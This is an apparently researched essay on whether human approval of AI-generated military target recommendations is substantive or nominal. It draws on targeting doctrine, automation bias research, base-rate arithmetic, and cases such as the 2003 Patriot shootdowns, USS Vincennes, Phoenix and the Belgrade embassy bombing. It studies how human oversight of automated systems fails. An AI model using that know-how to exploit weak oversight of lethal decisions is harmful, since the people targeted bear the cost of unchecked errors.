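# Nominal Human Review of AI Target Recommendations

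## What does it mean for a person to approve a machine's target?

A target recommendation system is software that proposes or ranks people, objects or places to attack and leaves approval to a person. The United States started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage for possible militant hideouts, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports. By March 2026, every US combatant command was using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Israel and Ukraine have fielded their own systems.

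Militaries that use this software usually answer worries about it by pointing to the human at the end of the process. The US position is that commanders always make the final call, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes much the same position in Israel. It therefore matters what that final call consists of, and whether a formal human approval catches the machine's errors and continues to catch them as the number of proposals grows. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that language models raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September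 2026.

### From sensor to strike

In an invented case, a drone films trucks coming and going at night from a warehouse on the edge of a town, and someone suspects that the warehouse stores rockets. Armies differ in what they do next, but the American process is unusually well documented. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, sets out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a digest of press reports on SoftwareSeni's company blog, the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not released it, so the 2018 edition is the latest that outsiders can read.

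First somebody has to notice the warehouse (detection) and then work out what it is and what it does for the enemy (identification). The trucks are easy to see, but analysts often have to infer the warehouse's function, according to *JP 3-60*. Software can do part of both jobs. One program picks trucks out of the video, and another links the site to phones or vehicles that turned up elsewhere.

An analyst then opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material on the warehouse. The proposed target and its supporting file make up the target nomination. Software can be used at this step too, to pull material from many data feeds at once. When the file meets a set standard, the warehouse goes onto a list of candidate targets.

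The next two checks are vetting and validation. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines vetting as an assessment of how accurate the intelligence behind the target is. Validation is the check on whether an attack would comply with the law of war and serve the commander's objectives, and whether the target still matters. If the warehouse stores flour, vetting is the check most likely to reveal it. But even in doctrine, this most thorough check of the facts is optional. *JP 3-60* reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, on the grounds that vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take attention away from the risky ones. The commander may also attack despite an unfavourable vetting result.

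A military lawyer also reviews the nomination but works from the file, which limits what the review can find. In February 2026 a missile, probably American, hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which a US intelligence database still listed as part of a naval base. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that a legal review based on that outdated entry would not have exposed the mistake. Officials have said that AI is unlikely to have caused the error, but legal review has the same weakness whether a person or a machine compiled the file.

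Meanwhile, specialists match weapons to the warehouse and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will harm. Under *JP 3-60*, every weapon option needs such an estimate, commanders must not base their decision on that number alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the defense secretary or the president. According to Andersin, Israel's Fire Factory software calculates munition loads, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule.

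The commander, or a delegate, then approves a prioritised list on which the warehouse is one line among many. Staff condense the folders into short briefs for the planners, so the people closest to the decision may have seen the least drone footage. After the attack, analysts assess the damage, perhaps with the same image-recognition software that found the trucks. They could still discover the flour at this point, but if nobody looks for it, the nomination is recorded as a success.

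All of this assumes there is enough time. US Air Force doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets that staff can schedule in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late to schedule. In dynamic targeting, staff must make the same judgments in whatever time remains.

"The human in the loop" is thus several people: an analyst, a more senior officer on a validation board, a lawyer and a commander. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly describes verification as a chain of collection, analysis and classification that rarely comes down to one decision. A chain of four people can provide four chances to catch an error, but it can also lead each of them to assume that someone else has checked.

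### Finding, scoring and sorting

"AI targeting" covers tasks that have little in common for the reviewer. One is finding an object in an image. Manson, in a Carnegie Endowment interview, compared it to a James Bond chase through a market, with labels such as "motorbike," "vehicle" and "basket" popping up on screen. The reviewer can often catch mistakes in this task easily by looking at the same picture. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine security staff whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. A person watches the footage, sees that he carries no weapon, and takes no further action.

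Some software scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. It learns from people whom analysts have already labelled, then looks for others who resemble them in the data. According to press accounts, Israel's Lavender did this in Gaza. Andersin explains that someone who shares enough characteristics with a known participant in the fighting can receive the same label. A reviewer can't check that label by looking at a picture. A cousin, a landlord or a civil servant may have much the same contacts as a fighter, and to tell them apart a reviewer needs the underlying calls and messages, someone who understands them, and much more time than it takes to look at a photograph. Face recognition, which people sometimes group with this kind of scoring, tests only whether two images show the same person. A correct match doesn't show that the information in that person's file is accurate.

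Other software ranks or assembles targets already in a database. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can ask Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, for a list of targets by type, such as radar stations. Such a program can repeat errors in the database, even though it need not identify anything new and may seem as harmless as a search engine. If an entry is ten years out of date, the list will reproduce it in a neat format, and Orenstein worries that this gives an old mistake a false air of analytical confidence. Checking the list against the database won't reveal the mistake because the two will agree, so someone has to look at the building itself.

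Real systems mix these jobs. Still, a claim that "a human checks the output" means something different for each of them.

### What a score of 90 means

Many of these programs attach a number to each proposal. Andersin explains that a face-recognition program returns a confidence score rather than a plain yes or no. A person or a rule sets the threshold above which the score counts as a match. With a higher threshold, the program wrongly flags fewer people but misses more of those it is meant to find. Choosing the threshold therefore means deciding which mistakes to tolerate, and people make that decision before any reviewer sees a name.

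A score of 90 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of all the proposals scored 90 turn out to be true. A score may instead simply measure resemblance on a scale of 0 to 100. Even a program that was calibrated on its test data can lose its calibration when the setting changes, and Andersin lists dust, bad light and unrepresentative training images among the things that degrade face recognition in war. Checking calibration requires finding out afterwards who the people on the list really were, which is hard once they have been killed.

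A low false positive rate can also mislead a reviewer when real targets are rare. Andersin takes a population of 200,000 and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which makes 200 people wrongly flagged (the article prints 2,000, an arithmetic slip). To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 300 of the 200,000 belong to the armed group and the software finds 270 of them. The list then has about 470 names, and 200 of them, or 43 per cent, are wrong, even though the software correctly passes over 999 civilians in every 1,000. If 20,000 people belong to the group instead and the software again finds nine in ten, the list has 18,000 right names and 180 wrong ones, an error rate of 1 per cent. The software is identical in both cases, and a reviewer who sees one name and one score cannot tell which list it came from.

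The figure "90 per cent accurate", which appears in reports about Lavender, measures how often a system is right over some set of cases. It is of little use unless we know which cases were included and who decided what counted as right.

### Nominal and substantive review

A review is nominal when the person could in principle refuse the recommendation but does not test it. It is substantive when the person has the time, information and authority to find an error, and would refuse the recommendation if they found one.

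Time gets most of the attention of these conditions, but taken alone it is probably the least informative. An officer may need only ten seconds to see that a man in a video is holding a broom, but even an hour doesn't help if there is only a name and a score to look at. How much time is enough depends on what there is to examine, which is why the differences between kinds of software matter. Authority is harder to judge. A junior analyst may have a "reject" button but also a superior who wants to know why the list is short, and under US doctrine the intelligence agencies' objections are advisory, so a commander can override them.

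Wood and Rebera similarly write that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene because they understand the system poorly, cannot see all the relevant steps, or because human reactions are too slow. They add a psychological reason, that the person may defer to the machine. This is why the definition of substantive review needs its last clause, since a reviewer with enough time, full information and the authority to refuse can still approve a target without scrutiny.

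The test applies to the whole chain of reviewers, because commanders have always signed lists they did not personally check, and nobody sensible expects a general to listen to intercepted phone calls. If an analyst tested the nomination properly, the commander's quick signature does no great harm. If everyone in the chain relied on the software's output, or on a colleague who had relied on it, their signatures do not amount to a check. A high approval rate does not show which of these happened, since good reviewers of a good list would also approve nearly everything.

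### Automation bias and its opposite

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a description from earlier work, "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when an officer approves the flour warehouse because the software marked it as a rocket store. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an officer overlooks a clinic next door because no warning appeared on the screen. Errors of omission are harder to study in targeting because they leave no bad recommendation in the file.

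Haste seems to make the bias worse, according to research that Andersin cites. Kahn and colleagues also report a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has reason to think that checking the next one is a waste of effort.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. In targeting, this can kill people just as automation bias can, if the rejected output was correct. Kahn and colleagues treat the two as distinct tendencies. A person with strong automation bias cannot be averse, but a person without that bias may simply use the tool sensibly. Good review means rejecting the wrong proposals and keeping the right ones, so more scepticism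 does not automatically improve it.

Rubber-stamping can also result from orders rather than bias. If standing procedure tells officers to act on the list without further inquiry, training them to be more alert will not help much. Kahn and colleagues make an exception for this case when they attribute over-reliance to human error.

### Recommendation and autonomous weapon

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces a definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Target recommendation systems are a type of decision-support system, which offers suggestions that a person accepts or rejects. Wood and Rebera point out that the same image-recognition program can be part of either kind of system. The practical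 difference is that a supervised autonomous weapon goes ahead with an attack unless a person intervenes, while a recommendation leads to an attack only if a person accepts it.

Requiring a person to approve each target makes a system different from an autonomous weapon even when review is poor, because the person can stop approving targets. But how well this requirement guards against error depends on how well the person reviews each target. If the person approves every recommendation, the system will make the same mistakes as an autonomous weapon with the same software, only a few seconds later.

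The human role may also be changing. SoftwareSeni describes the unreleased US doctrine as shifting people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of the press reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that humans initiate action under the current rules and that AI may do so under human monitoring in the future. Sputnik's more cautious reading is safer while the doctrine is unpublished. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend its autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning because of concern about AI-generated target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

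## What did air defence accidents teach about approving machine outputs?

Air defence crews have worked with machine classifications since at least the 1980s, long before people reviewed target lists produced by machine learning. Their accidents are useful to study because investigators could compare the data on the crews' screens with the decisions the crews made.

Much of the record concerns Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so this mode is closer to a supervised autonomous weapon than to a target recommendation system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

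### Two friendly aircraft

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display instead showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It received no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

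Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its programmers had written criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and as a result a descending Tornado also met the criteria. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

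The crew had about a minute to decide and little information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no full picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

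American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the Army's existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, Patriot fire brought down his F/A-18 near Karbala. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's study of both accidents, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders had already tried to fix the problem. After the Tornado was shot down, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared, apparently because of radar interference. The officer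 in charge at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre ordered two launches. Each report seemed to corroborate the others and made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Hawley holds that the crews in both accidents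 did what the Army had trained them to do.

The public summaries don't settle which account is right, but either is a reason for caution about relying on an added review step. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because preparing to fire and approving the shot had become the same action. If Central Command is right, three groups looked, and each took the others' mistake as confirmation of its own. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the Army later separated preparation from approval with a feature named Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

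### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The crews had some good reasons to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, and none of the missiles did damage. Counting the two friendly aircraft, nine of eleven engagements were correct.

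The problem was that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot batteries shot down an aircraft on only two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of all engagements, though 11 engagements are too few to give a reliable rate. The same problem arises when a list of suspected fighters is drawn from a mostly civilian population. The Board thought that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control.

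Hawley traces the trust further back, to Patriot's designers, who adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a target. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance ruled out automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for step-by-step human control, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army was very pleased with the results. It then cut the training and experience of its crews, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The remaining training relied heavily on rote drills. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the accidents, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with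 a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

A press account in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators who saw false missile tracks on their screens and wondered whether the tracks were real. Such doubts are of little use if operators have no quick way to check the tracks.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in this reading, although a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. A bigger weakness is that the record contains only disasters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, for example, examines the Patriot accidents alongside three airliners shot down in 1988, 2014 and 2020. A crew that sees a false track and holds its fire leaves no accident report, so these cases can show how deference happens but not how often.

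### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that gathers radar tracks and other data and displays them on consoles and large screens. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The flight had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used, and was inside a commercial air corridor. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit.

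The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Soon after it took off, an operator picked up a momentary signal of a kind that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had left it. The operator announced an F-14, and hardly anyone questioned the label. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was descending, although that operator's console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of an attack unconsciously makes the evidence fit.

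The captain of the Vincennes, which was also fighting Iranian gunboats, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat, and had to make the final decision within a minute. The large screens could not display altitude, and the captain's principal adviser on air threats did not check it on a console within easy view. One officer told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues the officer knew to be reliable. When someone jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the engagement continued.

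Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis data had been his only source of information. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since the aircraft was approaching the ship and had not answered any warnings.

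Kahn and colleagues read the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Crowe's comments on the inquiry contradict this, because he wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft and that people still had to make that judgment. So the crew had no machine identification to reject, although they did have correct altitude data that they did not use.

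In both the Patriot and Vincennes cases, people who were short of time acted on the claim in front of them instead of looking for evidence. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a symbol on a screen, and senior officers on Vincennes accepted a colleague's increasingly agitated reports. Greater distrust of software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655, because the officers were relying on a person's reports.

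### How far the comparison holds

The Patriot crews had little time and could not see why the computer had classified a track a certain way. They rarely encountered errors with serious consequences, had learned to trust the system, and got little corrective feedback. Someone who reviews target nominations may face only some of these conditions.

The comparison is weakest on time. A real anti-radiation missile would have reached the battery very soon, and a crew that waited might have died. A warehouse suspected of storing rockets will usually still be there tomorrow. Some targets move, but for fixed sites and people's homes, commanders mostly choose the pace. If reviewers in Gaza spent only seconds on each name, as some press accounts claim and Kahn and colleagues doubt, their commanders probably chose that pace. Such haste is harder to excuse than a Patriot crew's and should be easier to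 change. But the analyst on shift doesn't set the pace. If a superior expects 50 files by the evening, the deadline may feel as fixed as a missile's arrival, and the analyst may defer to the software as the crew did.

Waiting alone also achieves less when reviewing a target file, because the file stays the same unless someone gathers more information. The Patriot radar would have kept measuring the Tornado, and the label would probably have changed.

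Feedback on mistakes is worse for target lists than for air defence. When an air defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, people soon notice that it is missing. A British spokesman confirmed soon afterwards that a Patriot battery had engaged the Tornado (PBS, 2003). American commanders heard on the day of the Vincennes shootdown that an airliner was overdue. Crowe first said publicly that the plane was diving outside its air corridor, but Fogarty's findings had corrected this by August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The findings on White's death took more than 20 months to appear, but people widely suspected the cause almost at once. The Air Force reacted by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

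An attack on the wrong house produces no such signal, because the attacking army has no missing crew to look for and its own records list the dead man as a militant. Reviewers may therefore see a long run of apparent successes, which can dull their vigilance whether or not the successes are real. Even fast feedback does not always prevent another mistake, since the second Patriot shootdown came only 11 days after the first.

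More people handle a target file than a radar track, but whether this helps depends on what each person adds. The British board thought that a better view of the wider airspace would have made the isolated Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more likely to recognise it as friendly. The operators in the F/A-18 case were in contact with one another and, according to Central Command, became more confident in the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers misses 30 per cent of wrong nominations. If they judge independently, under 3 per cent of the errors get past all three, compared with 30 per cent if two of them rely on whoever signed first.

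Learned scores also fail differently from Patriot's fixed rules. The British board could name the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones. A model trained on thousands of examples may have no comparable rule to tighten, and if it has learned to confuse civil servants with fighters, it can repeat the mistake across a whole list. The difference may be smaller for the person on duty, because the Patriot crew saw only a symbol and had no time to study the criteria behind it. Unlike a symbol, a reliable score also lets a reviewer give more attention to a 55 than to a 95.

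Some of this is out of the reviewer's control. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. Patriot's broad criteria support the claim about design. But the Army added Weapon Safe about two decades after fielding Patriot, so the claim about oversight may be too pessimistic.

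Training is easier to change than software, and the Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, concludes that such choices can reduce automation bias but cannot rule out accidents. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later Patriot tests, especially when events departed from the script. He recommends deeper expertise, but the wider evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's advice, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to make errors of omission. Reviewers of target lists may be less prone to automation bias than the Patriot crews of 2003, since West Point cadets in a recent experiment showed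 less of it than members of the public.

### What later evidence should show

If the Patriot pattern carries over, people who review target lists will probably approve nearly everything, though that alone proves little. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, is more revealing, and it should fall as recommendations arrive faster. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that they reject, should barely change when the software gets worse, for instance after a change of theatre. Reviewers will probably sign files without adding new evidence, and journalists, relatives or outside investigators are likely to find most of the errors that come to light. Extra time should make little difference unless reviewers also get more to examine.

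If the pattern does not carry over, we should expect the catch rate to hold up as the volume grows. We should also expect reviewers to spend longer on doubtful files and send some back for more intelligence, and commanders who control the pace to slow down after a mistake. Reviewers might even be too cautious and reject many correct nominations along with the wrong ones. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose, and few decisions have higher stakes than targeting.

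More accurate software would not prevent a repeat of Vincennes. The software would correctly display information that counted against an attack, such as a recent image of a school playground, but staff would pass over it because a trusted colleague had already described the site as a base.

The accidents also suggest looking at how armies reviewed target lists that analysts compiled by hand. If hurried people tend to accept whatever claim is in front of them, reviewers should have made the same mistakes with those lists, and machine learning would mainly have sent more proposals through a review that was already weak. If reviewers checked those lists carefully under similar pressure, more of the problem comes from the software.

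## Was target approval hurried before machine learning?

Commanders pressed for more targets long before software could supply them. In Vietnam, Kosovo and Afghanistan, people reviewed lists that other people had compiled, and in each war there is evidence that serious mistakes got through, though officials dispute some of it. But too little time to review each file does little to explain these mistakes. The best-documented one, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, happened about three weeks after work on the target began.

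### Quotas in Vietnam

The war in Vietnam had no stable front line, so American commanders relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead, to judge who was winning. The Phoenix programme, an American-backed South Vietnamese effort to break up the communists' underground political organisation, the "Viet Cong infrastructure", kept similar counts. It pooled intelligence from the police, the army and an amnesty programme. Officials recorded suspected members as "neutralised" when they were killed or captured, or when they defected.

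The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* (1969) lists 15,776 neutralisations for 1968: 11,290 people captured, 2,255 killed and 2,231 who defected. Phoenix's goal for 1969 was 1,800 a month. By the end of August officials had reported 12,156, or 84 per cent of the goal for those eight months. A critic had evidently called the goal arbitrary. The CIA replied that it was no more arbitrary than other programmes' goals, since planners had started from what Phoenix could already do and added a margin as an incentive.

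In 1968 the monthly total passed 1,800 only in November and December, and in the first eight months of 1969 it averaged about 1,520. In February 1969 the authorities tightened the definition of a member. The CIA counted this in the programme's favour, because the goal had been set before the definition changed. But the change also suggests that the total depended partly on whom officials agreed to count.

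Officials in Washington saw these figures in highly aggregated form. The CIA conceded that the figures were approximate, that they were most useful to people far from the events, and that a district chief didn't need them. The totals showed how many people the districts had reported and how senior those people supposedly were, but not whether a particular dead man had ever worked for the Viet Cong.

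Vietnam Veterans Against the War charges that village officials filled monthly quotas of enemy dead and listed anyone killed as an enemy agent, and that many suspects bribed their way free. The official totals can't show whether this is true, because they count false reports the same way as true ones. There was room for abuse, because Phoenix also counted people whom the army and police had killed or captured in their ordinary operations, and an official could have labeled the dead as enemy agents afterward.

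A quota can also distort an honest count. Citizendium's *Phoenix Program* argues that evaluators mistook a measure of performance (how many people the programme removed) for a measure of effectiveness (whether the insurgency was getting weaker). The CIA (1968) reported 11,066 neutralisations from January to October of that year, against an estimated 82,000 members still active. Of those neutralised, some 83.5 per cent had served at village or hamlet level, and the Viet Cong could easily replace most of them. In its 1969 comments, the CIA reasonably replied that any political organisation has far more followers than leaders, and that intelligence about the leaders comes from rounding up followers. Still, if a courier counts as much towards the quota as a district chief, an official who is short of the quota will go after couriers.

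The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix*, a briefing pack for an official due to testify, proposed flatly denying the worst accusation, that Phoenix was an "illegal assassination program". The 1968 figures give the denial some support, since officials recorded five captures for every death, but they don't show how many of the captured or the dead had been correctly listed. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) describes a continuing dispute between admirers who call Phoenix devastatingly effective and critics who call it merciless.

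### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its campaign against Kosovo's Albanians, and soon ran short of targets. According to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, as many as 80 per cent of strikes in the first month were repeat strikes on fixed targets, partly because NATO's political leaders had approved so few others. Aircrews called this "bouncing rubble". The alliance's master file of targets then grew from 169 to more than 976. But approval remained slow to the end, so the pressure fell mainly on the people who had to find new targets.

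The CIA, which did not normally assemble target nominations on its own, was among those who helped. Its officers proposed the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement directorate, as George Tenet (1999), the agency's director, told Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. They had its street address but needed coordinates, and none of their three maps marked the building. An officer therefore estimated its position with an approximate land navigation technique that soldiers use to locate distant objects. The building the officer picked out was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

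The CIA then reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody presented the method or asked about it, so the file went forward with no warning that the location was uncertain. Military reviewers next compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, which an analyst at the US mapping agency had entered for the same target. The two sets matched. Tenet called this process circular. It could catch a typing error, but it could not show that the building was the wrong one.

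Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the coordinates. This check could have caught the error because it used information that did not come from the nomination. But every database that included the Chinese embassy still listed the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away, so checking several databases was no better than checking one. The satellite pictures showed no flags or seals that might have made someone suspicious. The collateral damage estimate relied on the same incomplete records and showed no sensitive sites nearby.

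The reviewers were careful about some things. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, told the same hearing that planners had noticed a sports facility close by and scheduled the attack for midnight so that nobody would be in it. They had also asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target and how to limit the damage. The approval process did not normally include checking whether the coordinates were right. Hamre added that a review that should have taken place in Washington never did, because the file arrived from the command in Europe looking complete and people took it at face value. Tenet said that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it".

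More time would have helped only if someone had used it to ask new questions. American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and some CIA employees knew where it was, but nobody consulted them. The outdated record at Minab in 2026 was a similar error.

One intelligence officer came close to stopping the attack. The officer had no role in the nomination, heard of it by chance, and remembered that the directorate was a block from the marked building. Three days before the bombing, the officer telephoned the military headquarters in Naples to say so, without knowing that the building was on a strike list. On the day of the bombing, the officer called again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. Those who took the call say they understood that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate, and neither side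 raised the doubt with a superior.

Hamre confirmed that the military was looking hard for more targets because the war had lasted longer than expected. Tenet refused to use time pressure as an excuse, and nobody at the hearing testified that haste had made a reviewer skip a check. The demand for targets more likely contributed indirectly, by bringing in an organisation that had no written procedure for nominating them. The embassy was the only target that organisation nominated in the whole war.

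Hamre said in defence that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9 per cent of them, and that strikes on more than 900 targets had caused about 30 cases of unintended damage. The 99.9 per cent figure probably accounts only for location errors that somebody noticed. This error came to light at once because China complained, but a mistaken strike on an ordinary office block might not have.

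Hamre promised that future files for targets in cities would state how analysts found the location and how confident they were in it. The CIA dismissed one employee, disciplined six others and praised the officer who had raised doubts, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing did not accept the American apology.

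### Names on a list in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, the Joint Prioritized Effects List named the individuals whom US and allied forces meant to kill or capture. It had 744 names in September 2010, according to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, which draws on leaked military documents. Each name had a priority from one to four. Of the 44 people listed for Kunar province, one had priority one and more than 80 per cent had priority three. The standard for adding a name may not have been high. According to a slide about one district, there were over a dozen active targets, and most were already on a targeting list or "easily could be".

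The pace of operations was fast. One special operations task force carried out more than 1,800 night operations in the year to September 2012, about five a night, and reported capturing or killing 1,239 targets and 709 of their associates. American drone strikes in the country rose by 72 per cent from 2011 to 2012. A former member of SEAL Team 6, an elite Navy unit, later said that by 2010 such troops were chasing "street thugs". Most of the people counted in the Phoenix totals were likewise low-level, village cadres.

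A single strike could still involve a lot of paperwork and waiting. In October 2012 officers asked for approval to kill Qari Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander. Their request required intercepted signals that matched the target, a continuous video track, visual identification within 24 hours of the strike and a low probability of collateral damage. It also included a confidence scale from one to ten, marked between nine and ten. A drone then followed a man from a compound where Munib was known to sleep, and fired. The report on the strike recorded the dead man as an enemy killed in action while confirmation that he was Munib was still pending.

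The weak point in such a file is often the evidence linking a phone to a person. Some aircraft carried equipment that located a particular SIM card by imitating a mobile phone tower. If analysts have attached the wrong name to the card, better tracking makes the drone more likely to reach the wrong man.

In *The Takhar attack*, Clark (2011) concluded that something close to this happened in September 2010. The NATO-led force announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar province. Clark, an analyst at a research organisation in Afghanistan, found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. The investigation included interviews with survivors, police officers, senior officers of the unit that carried out the attack, and Amin, who was alive in Pakistan. The military maintained that Amin and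 Amanullah were the same man and that it had killed the right person. The Afghanistan Analysts Network reported that a London judge later refused to let a related case proceed to judicial review.

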